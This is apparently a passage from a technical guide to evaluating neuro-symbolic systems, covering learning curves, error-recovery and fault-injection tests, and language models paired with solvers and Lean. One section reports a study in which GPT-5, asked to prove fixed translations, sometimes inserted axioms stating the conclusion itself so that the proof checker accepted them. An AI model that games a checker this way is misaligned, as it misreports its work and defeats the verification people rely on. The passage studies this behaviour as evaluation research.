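| Dataset and number of labels | No penalty | Semantic loss | Ladder network |
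|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 78.5 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| FASHION, 100 | 69.5 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| FASHION, 1,000 | 80.9 | 89.7 | 86.5 |

The penalty raised accuracy by about 20 points on MNIST and 17 on FASHION with 100 labels, but made almost no difference when all the images were labeled. The small-data argument predicts this pattern, but the rule accounts for only part of the gain.

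The network with the penalty also learned from 49,900 unlabelled MNIST images, which the network without it did not use. The ladder network, a purely neural method that also uses unlabelled images, did slightly better on MNIST and worse on FASHION. Xu and colleagues also tried a penalty that discourages uncertain predictions but contains no logical rule. It reached 96.3% on MNIST with 100 labels, which accounts for nearly 18 of the 20 points, so the logical form of the rule added about two.

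The figure of 100 labels also excludes the validation set, which developers use to choose settings. Xu and colleagues set aside 10,000 images for this purpose. Someone with only 100 labels could not have tuned the system the same way.

### Satellite and aerial images with few labels

Results on real images are much more modest. *Prototype-Rule Neurosymbolic Regularization for Rank-Constrained Tensor Neural Networks under Label Scarcity* (Protopapadakis, Makantasis and Giannoutakis, 2026) tests a neural network on identifying what covers the ground in four images that record more than 100 wavelengths of light at each pixel. The paper adds one rule to the network: its internal representation of a pixel should be closer to the prototype, or typical example, of the correct class than to any other prototype.

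They trained the network with between 2 and 20 labelled pixels per class and measured the change in the F1 score, averaged over classes.

| Labelled pixels per class | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from the rule (points) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The average gain was positive but below one point at every size, and it didn't grow steadily as labels became scarcer. Of the 32 trend lines the researchers fitted, 22 sloped towards a larger gain with fewer labels, but none of the four network designs showed a statistically significant trend. The rule always helped in the Botswana scene, by 1.1 to 2.9 points, but reduced the score at six of the seven sizes in the Salinas scene.

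This is a careful test of one weak rule. The rule adds no expert knowledge about crops or buildings, because its prototypes come from the same few labelled pixels that the network trains on. On CLEVR, by contrast, the developers supplied every reasoning step. The difference between the two results fits the idea that rules reduce the need for training data to the extent that they replace something the network would otherwise have to learn, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

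### Neural systems that also learn from few examples

Some purely neural systems now do very well with little task data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a network for tables such as patient records. Given labelled rows and new unlabelled ones, it predicts the missing labels without adjusting its weights. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it was more accurate than earlier methods. In classification, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest competitors that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, extended the range to 50,000 rows.

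Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the transformation and apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau describes a recursive network with only 7 million weights that improves its answer over many passes. The paper reports that it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation later measured about 40% and 6%. Large pretrained models have since scored far higher.

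Both systems started with some knowledge, however. TabPFN had trained on about 130 million artificial tables, generated by a program that contains its developers' assumptions about how columns can depend on one another. The recursive network trained on up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with, for example, the colours swapped or the grid rotated. Those copies express the knowledge that colours are interchangeable and orientation doesn't matter, which a symbolic system could state as two rules.

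These results weaken the claim that learning from few examples requires symbols. They also suggest that evaluators would do better to ask whether rules are the easiest way to supply the missing knowledge. Sometimes a well-written prompt for a foundation model may be enough, as *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* argues.

### A test procedure

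The evaluator should first choose a target, such as 90% accuracy, and set aside test data that doesn't closely resemble the training data. In the Salinas scene, the network without the rule scored 82% when test pixels could be near training pixels and 58% when Protopapadakis and colleagues kept them apart. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, so memorisation probably raised the first score.

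The evaluator should then put the training examples in random order and train both versions of the system on the first 100, the first 200 and so on. Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so a change in accuracy is less likely to come from an entirely different selection of examples. A lucky selection can affect the results a great deal when there are few examples, so the evaluator should repeat the process with at least five random orders. Protopapadakis and colleagues did this, but used the same starting weights throughout, so their study can't show how much the results depend on those weights. It would be better to use several sets of starting weights for each order.

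Training time also needs a consistent rule. If every run makes the same number of weight updates, a small subset passes through the network many more times than a large one. Stopping each run when validation accuracy stops improving avoids that problem, but the validation examples then count toward the data budget.

The evaluator can then plot accuracy against the number of examples. A single point on this learning curve can be misleading, as in this invented example of a system that classifies medical scans:

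| Training scans | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with rules | 79% | 86% | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Accuracy without rules | 61% | 73% | 83% | 90% | 94% |

For a target of 90%, the rules reduce the number of scans needed from 1,000 to 400. For a target of 94%, the version without rules needs 2,000 scans, and the version with rules never reaches it. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) reports a real case of this kind, with curves averaged over eight runs. A symbolic method did better with few images, but on two harder datasets the neural method was more accurate in the end.

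The evaluator should also repeat the rule ablations and measure concept accuracy at each size.

Finally, the report should list everything that either version learned from: pretraining data, unlabelled examples, validation labels, concept annotations and annotated programs. For example, *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) describes a predecessor of the Concept Learner. That system's learning curve is measured in question-answer pairs, but the system had also trained on 270 annotated programs. Using fewer training examples doesn't always reduce annotation. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* used rules to discard about half of the training data without losing performance, but choosing what to discard required the correct answers, so the method saved computation but not annotation.

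### What it costs to write down the knowledge

Someone also has to supply the rules. Hitzler and colleagues write that extra knowledge always takes effort, because people have to acquire it, put it in a suitable form and make sure that it is relevant. Experts can specify prototypes fairly easily, but knowledge about causes is hard to obtain and check.

The same report states that annotating a medical image can cost as much as $50. Suppose the scans in the example cost that much, a radiologist needs 100 hours at $150 to write and check the rules, and an engineer needs 80 hours at $100 to build them into the system. The developers also annotate the concepts in 60 scans, to make sure that the system has learned them correctly. The hours and wages are assumptions, and the costs for reaching 90% accuracy are:

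| Cost | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training scans | 400 × $50 = $20,000 | 1,000 × $50 = $50,000 |
| Concept check | 60 × $50 = $3,000 | – |
| Radiologist | 100 × $150 = $15,000 | – |
| Engineer | 80 × $100 = $8,000 | – |
| Total | $46,000 | $50,000 |

The rules reduce the number of training scans by 60% but the total cost by only 8%. If annotation cost less than about $43 per scan, the rules would cost more than they saved. At $5 per scan, the total cost would be $25,300 with the rules and $5,000 without them.

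The result also depends on how reliable the learning curves are. If the number of scans saved ranged from 300 to 800 across random orders, the outcome would range from a loss of $11,000 to a saving of $14,000. The choice of baseline could matter even more. A pretrained network that reached 90% with 500 scans would cost $25,000 to train, much less than either version in the table.

A second hospital with the same kind of scans could reuse the rules, which would lower its costs. It would pay $23,000 for 400 training scans and a concept check, plus the cost of adapting the rules and keeping them up to date.

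For a rare disease, the other 600 scans may not exist. The developers then have to decide whether using the rules to raise accuracy from 83% to 90% with 400 scans is worth $26,000.

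## Measuring error recovery

Rules that developers write to reduce the need for training data can also reveal mistakes once the system is in use. If a system reads two digits on a form as 4 and 6, but the form gives their total as 9, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. A plain network that only reads digits has no such check, although it may be less confident about the digit it misread.

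Recovering from an error takes up to four steps, and symbols can help with each:

- Detecting the error: a broken rule can expose a mistake even when the network is confident.
- Locating it: the mistake must involve one of the concepts in the broken rule, if the rule itself is right.
- Repairing it: a solver can list the readings that satisfy the rules.
- Not repeating it: the repaired reading can become a training label.

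An evaluator should measure each step separately, because a system may be good at one and bad at another. Sarker and colleagues' definition also requires the neuro-symbolic design to make recovery easier, so each measurement needs a baseline.

### Two digits that should add up to 9

Suppose two images show a 4 and a 5, and the system gets their sum, 9, from another source, such as a printed total. For the first image, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "4" and 0.1 to "3". For the second, it assigns 0.6 to "6" and 0.4 to "5". The most likely reading is 4 and 6, which add up to 10, so the system detects an error.

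The rule can't show which digit is wrong. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and two of them, (4, 5) and (3, 6), differ from the reading in only one digit. The network's confidence has to decide between them:

- (4, 5): 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- (3, 6): 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The system chooses 4 and 5, which is correct. But suppose the network had given the first image 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "3", and the second 0.9 for "6" and 0.1 for "5". The network's reading would still be 4 and 6, but now (3, 6) would score 0.36 and (4, 5) only 0.06. The system would choose 3 and 6, so both digits would be wrong instead of one, and the result would pass the check.

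If the network reads a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6, the sum is still 9 and the system detects no error. A sum check detects every error in a single digit, because changing one digit changes the sum. When both digits are wrong, there are 81 possible readings, and 9 of them add up to 9. If all were equally likely, the check would miss about 11% of double errors. But the errors that remain after training are not spread so evenly. The reasoning shortcut that turns every 4 into a 3 and every 5 into a 6 produces an undetectable error every time it reads this pair.

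Detection also depends on redundant information. In ordinary MNIST addition, the system calculates the sum from the digits it has read, so the sum and the digits always agree. Sudoku has much more redundancy, so a misread digit often duplicates another in its row, column or box. Testing any system therefore starts with establishing what its concepts could conflict with, because its rules cannot detect errors if no conflict is possible.

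### Checking and abstaining: SimpleMind

A system that detects a conflict can decline to answer. *SimpleMind Adds Thinking to Deep Neural Networks* (Choi, Wahi-Anwar and Brown, 2022) describes a framework for medical images that does this. One application checks chest X-rays to see whether the tip of a breathing tube is in the right place, 3 to 7 cm above the carina, where the windpipe divides into the two main airways.

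SimpleMind estimates the position of the carina in two ways. One neural network outputs the position directly. Another outlines the windpipe, and the system takes a second estimate from the lower end of that outline. If the two estimates don't match, the system reports that it cannot reliably identify the carina.

Disagreement between the two networks does not show which estimate is wrong, and the check only works if they fail on different images. Suppose each network misplaces the carina in 100 of 1,000 X-rays. If the errors are independent, both networks will be wrong on about 10 images and exactly one will be wrong on about 180. The system would then miss at most those 10 errors, compared with 100 for a single network, but it would give no answer for at least the 180 X-rays, about half of which the first network had read correctly. If both networks fail on the same 100 blurred images,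 and in the same way, the check detects none of the errors.

In another application, a network outlined the kidneys on a CT scan but also included a stray region elsewhere. SimpleMind corrected the outline by discarding that region, using rules about the kidneys' size and their position relative to the spine.

Choi and colleagues claim all four properties for SimpleMind, but they measured the benefit of automatic tuning, not error recovery or the other three properties. They tried about 300 combinations of settings for outlining the prostate on MRI scans. The best combination scored 0.833 on their combined measure, against 0.78 for settings tuned by hand, and its outlines of the whole prostate had an average overlap score of 0.842 out of 1. They chose the settings on the same 10 scans that produced these scores, so the figures are probably optimistic.

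The evidence for error recovery consists of example images, including the kidney repair. For the breathing tube, the paper shows one correctly placed tube and two misplaced ones. The check on the carina is a sensible design, but the paper shows no case in which the two estimates of the carina disagree. Choi and colleagues cite separate publications on these applications, but in this paper they don't report how many errors the checks caught or missed, or how often the checks rejected a good result.

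### Locating errors in aircraft records

Basciano, Antenori and colleagues (2026), in *NeSySpec*, inserted known errors to measure how well their system detects and locates them. The system, built on Logic Tensor Networks, checks aircraft specifications against 12 relations. One is that a wing's aspect ratio equals its span squared divided by its area. If the three numbers in a record break this relation, any of them could be wrong.

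When more than one field could be wrong, other relations can indicate which is more likely. For example, changing the wing area also changes the aircraft's mass per square metre of wing, and the new value may be implausible for that class of aircraft. The system changes one field at a time to find the one most likely to be wrong, then proposes the smallest change that makes the record consistent. If a field is missing, the system skips the relations that need it and lists them as unchecked.

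The researchers tested the system on 16 aircraft types that they had kept out of training:

| Task | NeSySpec | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Name the violated relation | 94.2% | 79.5% (classical diagnosis) |
| Find the altered field | 59.3% | 30.6% (fewest changes, ties broken at random) |

The second comparison method would have reached 45.3% if it had broken every tie correctly, so luck with ties doesn't fully explain the advantage.

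The two rows use different sets of errors, which may partly explain why finding the altered field looks much harder than naming the violated relation. For the first row, the researchers enlarged each error until it broke a relation and discarded it if it never did. For the second, they counted a record as wrong if an edit had changed it by more than a fixed tolerance, whether or not the edit broke a relation. Under this stricter labelling, the system's score for judging individual relations fell from 0.795 to 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who inserts only errors that break a rule will therefore overestimate how many errors the rules can detect.

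The part of NeSySpec that checks the records learns its tolerances from data but contains no neural network. These results are good evidence that rules can help locate errors in written records, but weaker evidence about errors a network makes when reading an image.

### Repair by abduction

Abductive revision looks for the concept assignment that satisfies the rules and is closest to the network's predictions. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that first flags the concepts that may be wrong and then uses a solver to replace them.

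The first stage is usually the bottleneck. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so there are 2⁸¹ possible sets of wrong cells. Ordinary abductive learning tries one set after another, using the solver to check whether the remaining cells allow a solution. Hu and colleagues estimate that this can take more than a billion queries for one puzzle.

Their method, Abductive Reflection, replaces the search with a second output of the neural network, which marks each cell as trusted or suspect. The system erases the suspect cells and calls the solver once to fill them in. Training rewards the network when erasing those cells makes the grid more consistent with the rules, so this part of the training needs no correct solutions. It also penalizes the network for marking more than about a fifth of the cells as suspect.

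Hu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the suspect cells in Sudoku puzzles made of handwritten digits, using the same network, rules and solver for each.

| How the system chooses suspect cells | Errors marked | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, as in ordinary abductive learning | timed out | timed out |
| The fifth of cells with the lowest network confidence | 82.6% | 64.3% |
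| NASR, a separately trained error detector | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| Abductive Reflection | 99.0% | 93.5% |

The confidence method is a good baseline because it does not use the rules to find errors. Its results were worse partly because low confidence can reflect accidental patterns in the training data. In one example, an error in one cell also lowered the network's confidence in another cell of the same box, apparently because certain digits had often appeared together in those two cells.

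The study does not report how many correct cells each method marked. A fifth of the grid is about 16 cells, and many may have been correct. False alarms do little harm in Sudoku because the solver can usually work out an erased digit from the others. A solver could not reconstruct an erased finding on an X-ray. Marking more cells also makes it easier to catch errors. When the confidence method marked 40% of the cells, it caught 93.2% of the errors and solved 77.2% of the puzzles.

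Whether repair is worthwhile depends on the alternative. On puzzles given as typed digits, the network alone solved 55.6%, and Abductive Reflection raised this to 97.4%. But the solver alone solved 100% in almost the same time as Abductive Reflection. With a much slower solver, Abductive Reflection reduced the time from 105.8 to 31.9 seconds.

Handwritten puzzles are a fairer test, because a solver that receives a misread digit may find no solution. An image network with 99.6% accuracy per digit, followed by the solver, completed 67.8% of the puzzles, close to the 72% expected when errors accumulate over 81 images (0.996⁸¹). Abductive Reflection reached 93.5%, but only with extra pretraining for its image network. Without it, the figure was 77.8%, with a spread of about 6 points between runs, so its lead over the simpler system is less certain.

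### Learning from a repair

The last step is to train the network on the repaired concepts, as abductive learning does with its pseudo-labels. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) describes a version that starts from a pretrained network, revises its predictions for unlabelled data and can repeat the cycle until the predictions stop changing.

In *EM-NeSy* (2026), the symbolic part can weight every reading that fits the rules by its probability, instead of committing to one repair. In the first digit example, (4, 5) gets a weight of 0.36/0.42, or 86%, and (3, 6) gets 14%. The network then learns mainly that the second image shows a 5. When the calculation is exact, the training signal is the same as in standard probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog.

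"Not repeating an error" is therefore ordinary neuro-symbolic training applied after a mistake, and it has the same weakness. With the less favourable probabilities, (3, 6) would get the 86%, and the network would learn to read a 4 as a 3. The evaluator should test this step on new images, both of the digits the system confused and of digits it already read correctly. If retraining reduces the share of 5s misread as 6s from 8% to 3% but raises the share of 6s misread as 5s from 2% to 9%, the system has only exchanged one error for another.

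### Corrections by people

A person can also correct the error. In a concept bottleneck model, a user can overwrite a wrong concept, and the final layer then recalculates the label. Marra and colleagues add that developers could use such corrections to fine-tune the system so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

Researchers usually measure the benefit with an intervention curve, which plots accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. *Measuring What Matters* defines the gain for a budget of *b* corrections per input:

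gain(*b*) = accuracy after at most *b* corrections − accuracy before any correction

Correcting a few concepts can greatly reduce a model's error. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports that when a model graded knee X-rays using 10 concepts, correcting two of them reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Models with similar accuracy before correction improved by different amounts, so an evaluator can't use concept and label accuracy to predict how much corrections will help.

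How much corrections help also depends on which concepts users correct. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a well-informed choice could reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual method, for the same number of corrections. The type of model matters too. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with hard (yes-or-no) concepts improved slowly over the first few corrections but became accurate after many.

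Researchers produce most of these curves by inserting the true concept values, which assumes a user who is always right. Real users' corrections are less reliable. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts' corrections generally lowered accuracy. Laypeople's corrections lowered the accuracy of an accurate model but maintained or raised that of an inaccurate one. When a model is already accurate, people have few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. The study also concludes that the models mostly did not rely on the concepts in the way participants expected.

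In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), the models that gained more from correct values also tended to lose more when given wrong ones. An evaluator should therefore produce at least two curves, one with true values and one with corrections by intended users, who may make mistakes.

### The two papers credited with error recovery

Neither of the two papers that Sarker and colleagues credited with error recovery tests whether a system can detect and repair its own mistakes.

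*Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh, 2018) presents a method for finding a small change to a rejected input that would make a neural network accept it. For a mortgage application, the result might be a range of debt-to-income ratios and interest rates. The change is "stable" if nearby values would also be accepted, and "symbolic" because the method describes a region of acceptable values with linear inequalities. The method found such changes for 85 of 100 rejected mortgage applications, 81 of 100 logic problems that a network had judged hard to solve, and 75 of 100 incomplete drawings of a cat.

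These corrections change the input and leave the network unchanged. In the mortgage example, this is the opposite of error recovery. The network was deliberately made cautious, and only 6% of the applicants it predicted would default did so. Most of its rejections were therefore mistakes, and the method shows applicants how to get around them.

The task with drawings comes closer to testing repair, because the researchers had removed lines from acceptable drawings and the method proposed lines to add. But a proposal counted as a success if the network accepted the new drawing, whether or not the added lines resembled the missing ones.

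The second paper, *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Vedantam, Desai and colleagues, 2019), has a stronger claim to error recovery. Like the Concept Learner, its system answers questions about images by running short programs. Given an image and an answer, it can also infer programs that would produce that answer. If the system answered wrongly and a user knew that the right answer was "no", these programs might show which step had gone wrong. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this with examples, but they don't use it to repair wrong answers.

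They do report one result that bears on the fourth step. On a small dataset called SHAPES, with annotated programs for 10% of the questions, the system initially translated 60% of questions into the correct program. After further training that included the answers, this rose to 91%, while a comparable system without the probabilistic design fell from 24% to 6%. So feedback from answers can correct earlier steps, at least in this design. But on the larger CLEVR dataset the improvement was less than one percentage point, and on both datasets it took place in training rather than in response to an error during use.

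By Sarker and colleagues' definition, the count of two out of 43 was probably too high. Abductive Reflection is a much clearer example of error recovery, because its developers measured both how many errors it found and how many puzzles it then solved.

### A fault-injection test

Fault injection means inserting known errors and counting what happens to them. The evaluator can insert errors in three places, each of which tests something different:

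- In the input, for example by smudging a digit. This tests the whole system, including the network's confidence.
- In the concepts, for example by changing a 5 to a 6 after the network has read it. This gives the evaluator exact control, but the network's probabilities no longer belong to the error, so it is a poor test of repairs that depend on them.
- In the rules or known facts, as in the ablation with wrong rules. This shows how many correct readings the system changes.

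The test errors should resemble those the system really makes, which the confusion matrix shows. Random errors are usually easier to detect than a consistent confusion between two concepts. The test also needs clean cases, some with harmless variation, to reveal false alarms. Basciano and colleagues did this by adding small random changes to correct records.

The main measures are:

- detection rate = faulty cases flagged / all faulty cases
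- false-alarm rate = clean cases flagged / all clean cases
- correct-repair rate = faulty cases fully repaired / all faulty cases
- harmful-repair rate = changes that leave more concepts wrong than before / all changes made

The table shows invented counts for a system that reads 1,000 pairs of digits and checks each pair against its recorded total. In 200 pairs, the evaluator smudged the images so that the network misreads at least one digit. In 16 of the clean pairs, the recorded total is wrong.

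| Outcome (invented counts) | 200 faulty pairs | 800 clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 16 | 784 |
| Flagged and passed to a person | 14 | 4 |
| Flagged and repaired correctly | 130 | – |
| Flagged and changed, but no better | 10 | 0 |
| Flagged and made worse | 30 | 12 |

The detection rate is 184/200 = 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 87% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate is 16/800 = 2%. The system repairs 130/200 = 65% of the faulty pairs. It makes 182 changes, of which 42 are harmful, so the harmful-repair rate is 42/182 = 23%.

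Repair is clearly worthwhile in this test, because it corrects 130 pairs and spoils only 12 that were right. But a fifth of the pairs were misread, which is far more than most systems would encounter in use. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs were misread and all the rates stayed the same, the system would correct about 65 pairs and spoil about 149 of the 9,900 correct ones (12/800 × 9,900), making the results worse overall. At these rates, automatic repair improves the results only if more than about 2.3% of pairs are misread.

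Passing every flagged pair to a person would avoid this damage, but the person would have to check about 290 of the 10,000 pairs to find 92 errors. That much checking may be acceptable for medical images but too expensive for parking tickets.

The baseline should be the same network without the rules, flagging its least confident readings instead. For a fair comparison, it should flag the same number of pairs, here 200. If it caught 150 of the faulty pairs, the rules would account for only 34 of the 184 detections.

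### How wrong rules "repair" correct readings

In the 12 spoiled pairs in the table, the network was right and the recorded total was wrong. Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5, and the network reads each correctly with a probability of 0.98, but someone has recorded the total as 8. The system detects a conflict and looks for pairs that add up to 8. The nearest are (3, 5) and (4, 4). If the network gave "3" a probability of 0.01 for the first image and "4" a probability of 0.005 for the second, the system chooses (3, 5). It rejects the correct reading however confident the network is, because the rule excludes any pair that doesn't add up to the recorded total.

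The probabilities can still show when a repair is doubtful. The original reading has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96 and the repair has a probability of 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, so the repair is 98 times less likely. In the first digit example, the correct repair was only 1.5 times less likely than the misreading (0.36 against 0.54). Developers could have the system ask a person whenever a repair is, say, more than 20 times less likely than the original reading. This works only if the network's probabilities are reliable, since a confident misreading would look just like a wrong total.

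A wrong rule does more damage than a single wrong total because it causes the same mistake every time it applies. If the rules capped sums at 17, the system would change every correctly read pair of 9s, for instance to a 9 and an 8. If it also trained on its repairs, the network would start to read some 9s as 8s, which would cause errors in other sums, such as 9 + 3.

Real rules have exceptions that their authors may overlook. SimpleMind's kidney rules describe the two kidneys as being at about the same level, on either side of the spine. Surgeons usually place a transplanted kidney lower, in the pelvis, so the system might discard a correct outline of it because of these rules.

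An evaluator can test for this by altering one rule at a time, running the system on clean cases and counting how many correct readings the system changes. The clean cases should include known exceptions, such as transplant patients, because even an unaltered rule can be wrong for them.

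## Applying the tests to language models coupled with solvers and proof checkers

Developers usually wrote the rules in the systems discussed so far, but in a now common design, a language model writes them. It translates a problem into formal statements, a program or a proof, and a symbolic tool executes or checks the result. The tool may be a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, or a proof checker, which tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. People no longer have to encode each new problem, but the model's mistakes can now affect the rules as well as the concepts.

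### Whether this design is neuro-symbolic

Researchers disagree about whether these systems count as neuro-symbolic. Marra and colleagues include them and name AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, as a prominent example. *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures* has a category that fits them well, in which a network and a symbolic reasoner exchange results until the output satisfies the constraints.

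In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) describe a stricter ideal, in which developers translate knowledge into a neural network's architecture and starting weights, preferably with a theorem showing that the network reasons correctly about it. They contrast this with adjusting the input of a misbehaving language model. A solver loop that adds error messages to the prompt makes this kind of adjustment, so it probably falls short of their ideal, although they do allow reasoning outside the network.

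Under this guide's broad definition, a system counts as neuro-symbolic if the network and the symbolic reasoning inform each other, as they do when the tool's output goes back to the model. The label makes no difference to the four tests, which compare a system with and without its symbolic part. It does matter when interpreting a success, because a theorem that a language model proved with a checker's help is no evidence that DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks would work on harder problems.

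### From a sentence to a solver and back

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop similar to those in many later systems. Suppose the problem is a puzzle about three books on a shelf: "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book. The red book is on the far left."

1. **Translate.** The model gives each book a different position from 1 to 3 and writes two conditions, blue > yellow and red = 1.
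2. **Solve.** A constraint solver searches the possible positions and finds red 1, yellow 2, blue 3.
3. **Return any error.** If the model had written "bleu > yellow", the solver would stop because no variable has that name. The software would then send the faulty version and the error message back to the model, along with examples of common mistakes and their remedies.
4. **Revise.** The model writes a new version, and the loop continues until the error messages stop or the model reaches the maximum number of revisions.

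Now suppose the model writes blue < yellow. The solver finds red 1, blue 2, yellow 3 and reports no error, because this is the correct answer to a different puzzle. If the puzzle also stated that the yellow book is directly to the right of the red one, the reversed condition would leave no solution, and the conflict would reveal the mistake. Detection depends on redundant information, as it does when a form gives the total of two digits.

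In 2023, this loop raised performance on five sets of logic problems by an average of 39.2% over ordinary prompting and 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning. The loop helped more on problems that required more steps. Pan and colleagues used models that are now long out of date, so these figures don't show how much the loop would help current models. But it is still true, as they noted, that the reasoning is faithful only if the translation is correct.

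Ishay and Lee (2026) report a larger test in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, with five models from 2024 and 2025. The models wrote programs in a logic language that can express rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". Average accuracy rose from 51.3% for the models alone to 78.0% with the solver. They attribute most of the gain to the revision loop. Their earlier systems translated each problem once and could not recover from a faulty program.

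The solver did not always improve accuracy. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 84.7% to 82.4%, on one test of conflicting rules, and o4-mini's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 72.7% on a planning test.

### Errors that the solver reports

An evaluator needs two figures for such a system, the execution rate (the share of translations that run) and the accuracy among those that run. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) describes these as the usual way to separate failures to run from wrong answers. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all problems answered correctly. If 90% of translations run and 80% of those give the right answer, the system solves 72% of the problems.

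Execution rates depend heavily on the model. On one benchmark in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), qwen3-coder-next produced 1,257 execution errors, while gpt-oss-120b made three errors of any kind. Developers can prevent many syntax errors by having the model build each formula from its parts. With this method, *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports errors in fewer than 5% of sentences.

Models can use the solver's messages to repair many errors. *SemOPT* (2026) gives figures for programs that solve optimisation problems, such as planning production at the lowest cost. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

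| Benchmark | Programs with an error at first | Share of these repaired | Programs still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | 33.1% | 64.1% | 11.9% |
| ComplexLP | 34.2% | 74.7% | 8.7% |
| ComplexOR | 46.8% | 81.8% | 8.5% |

Most of the benefit of repeated revision tends to come early. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) tested models that write formal specifications for programs. The first round of revision fixed 53.7% of syntax errors, 65% of failures in conditions that must hold when a program ends, and 79% of failures in conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop. The repair rates fell with each round, and the overall success rate rose only from 16% to 20%. Extrapolating from the first round would have predicted that three rounds would fix about 90% of syntax errors, so an evaluator should report each round separately.

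### Mistranslations that run without errors

A repaired translation may still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English requirements into temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the doors never open while the lift is moving". About 10.5% of its outputs failed a check at first, and the repair module recovered 87.3% of those. After repair, 93.7% of all outputs were well formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the correct formula.

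The repaired formulas were right less often than the others (18.4% versus 29.1%), probably because harder sentences cause both kinds of error. The high repair rate means only that most formulas eventually passed a check.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for mistranslations of 303 logic problems. Each problem gives some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, translated the premises into the language of the Lean proof assistant and tried to prove the conclusion or its opposite. The models could revise their attempts up to three times after an error message.

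When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, Lean accepted 87–99% of its outputs. When the model could choose its answer and chose "true" or "false", it was right 94–98% of the time. Kim and colleagues also told the models to prove each conclusion true and, in a separate run, to prove it false. A faithful translation allows at most one of these proofs. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, so there was little sign of systematic cheating.

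Problems appeared when the researchers fixed the translation before asking for the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. In more than half of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Such additions are easy to detect by comparing the translation before and after the proof step. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the fixed translation, but its errors were in the translation itself, so this comparison could not reveal them.

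Such errors can be hard to find. In one case from the earlier experiment, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, then answered "true" when the correct answer was "false". Another language model, acting as judge, missed the mistake. An evaluator should therefore have people compare a sample of the formal statements, including some that led to correct answers, with the original sentences.

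### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is the strongest case for this design. A user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. According to Lean's reference manual, this protects against incomplete proofs and unintentional bugs in the tools that help write them, but the check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning and nobody has added unsound axioms.

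For high-risk cases, Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement separately, and the tool checks that the submission proves that exact statement. The tool would catch a proof of a different theorem, but it can't check whether the person wrote the right statement.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, learned by attempting proofs that Lean then checked. People translated that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof's success on them is evidence that it can prove formal statements but doesn't show whether it can translate problems into Lean.

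The results of autumn 2026 went much further. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude, on 20 November. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had certified both the statement and the proof. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, which guards against bugs in any single checker, such as one found in Lean itself that could let a false proof through.

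### Whether the formal statement is the right one

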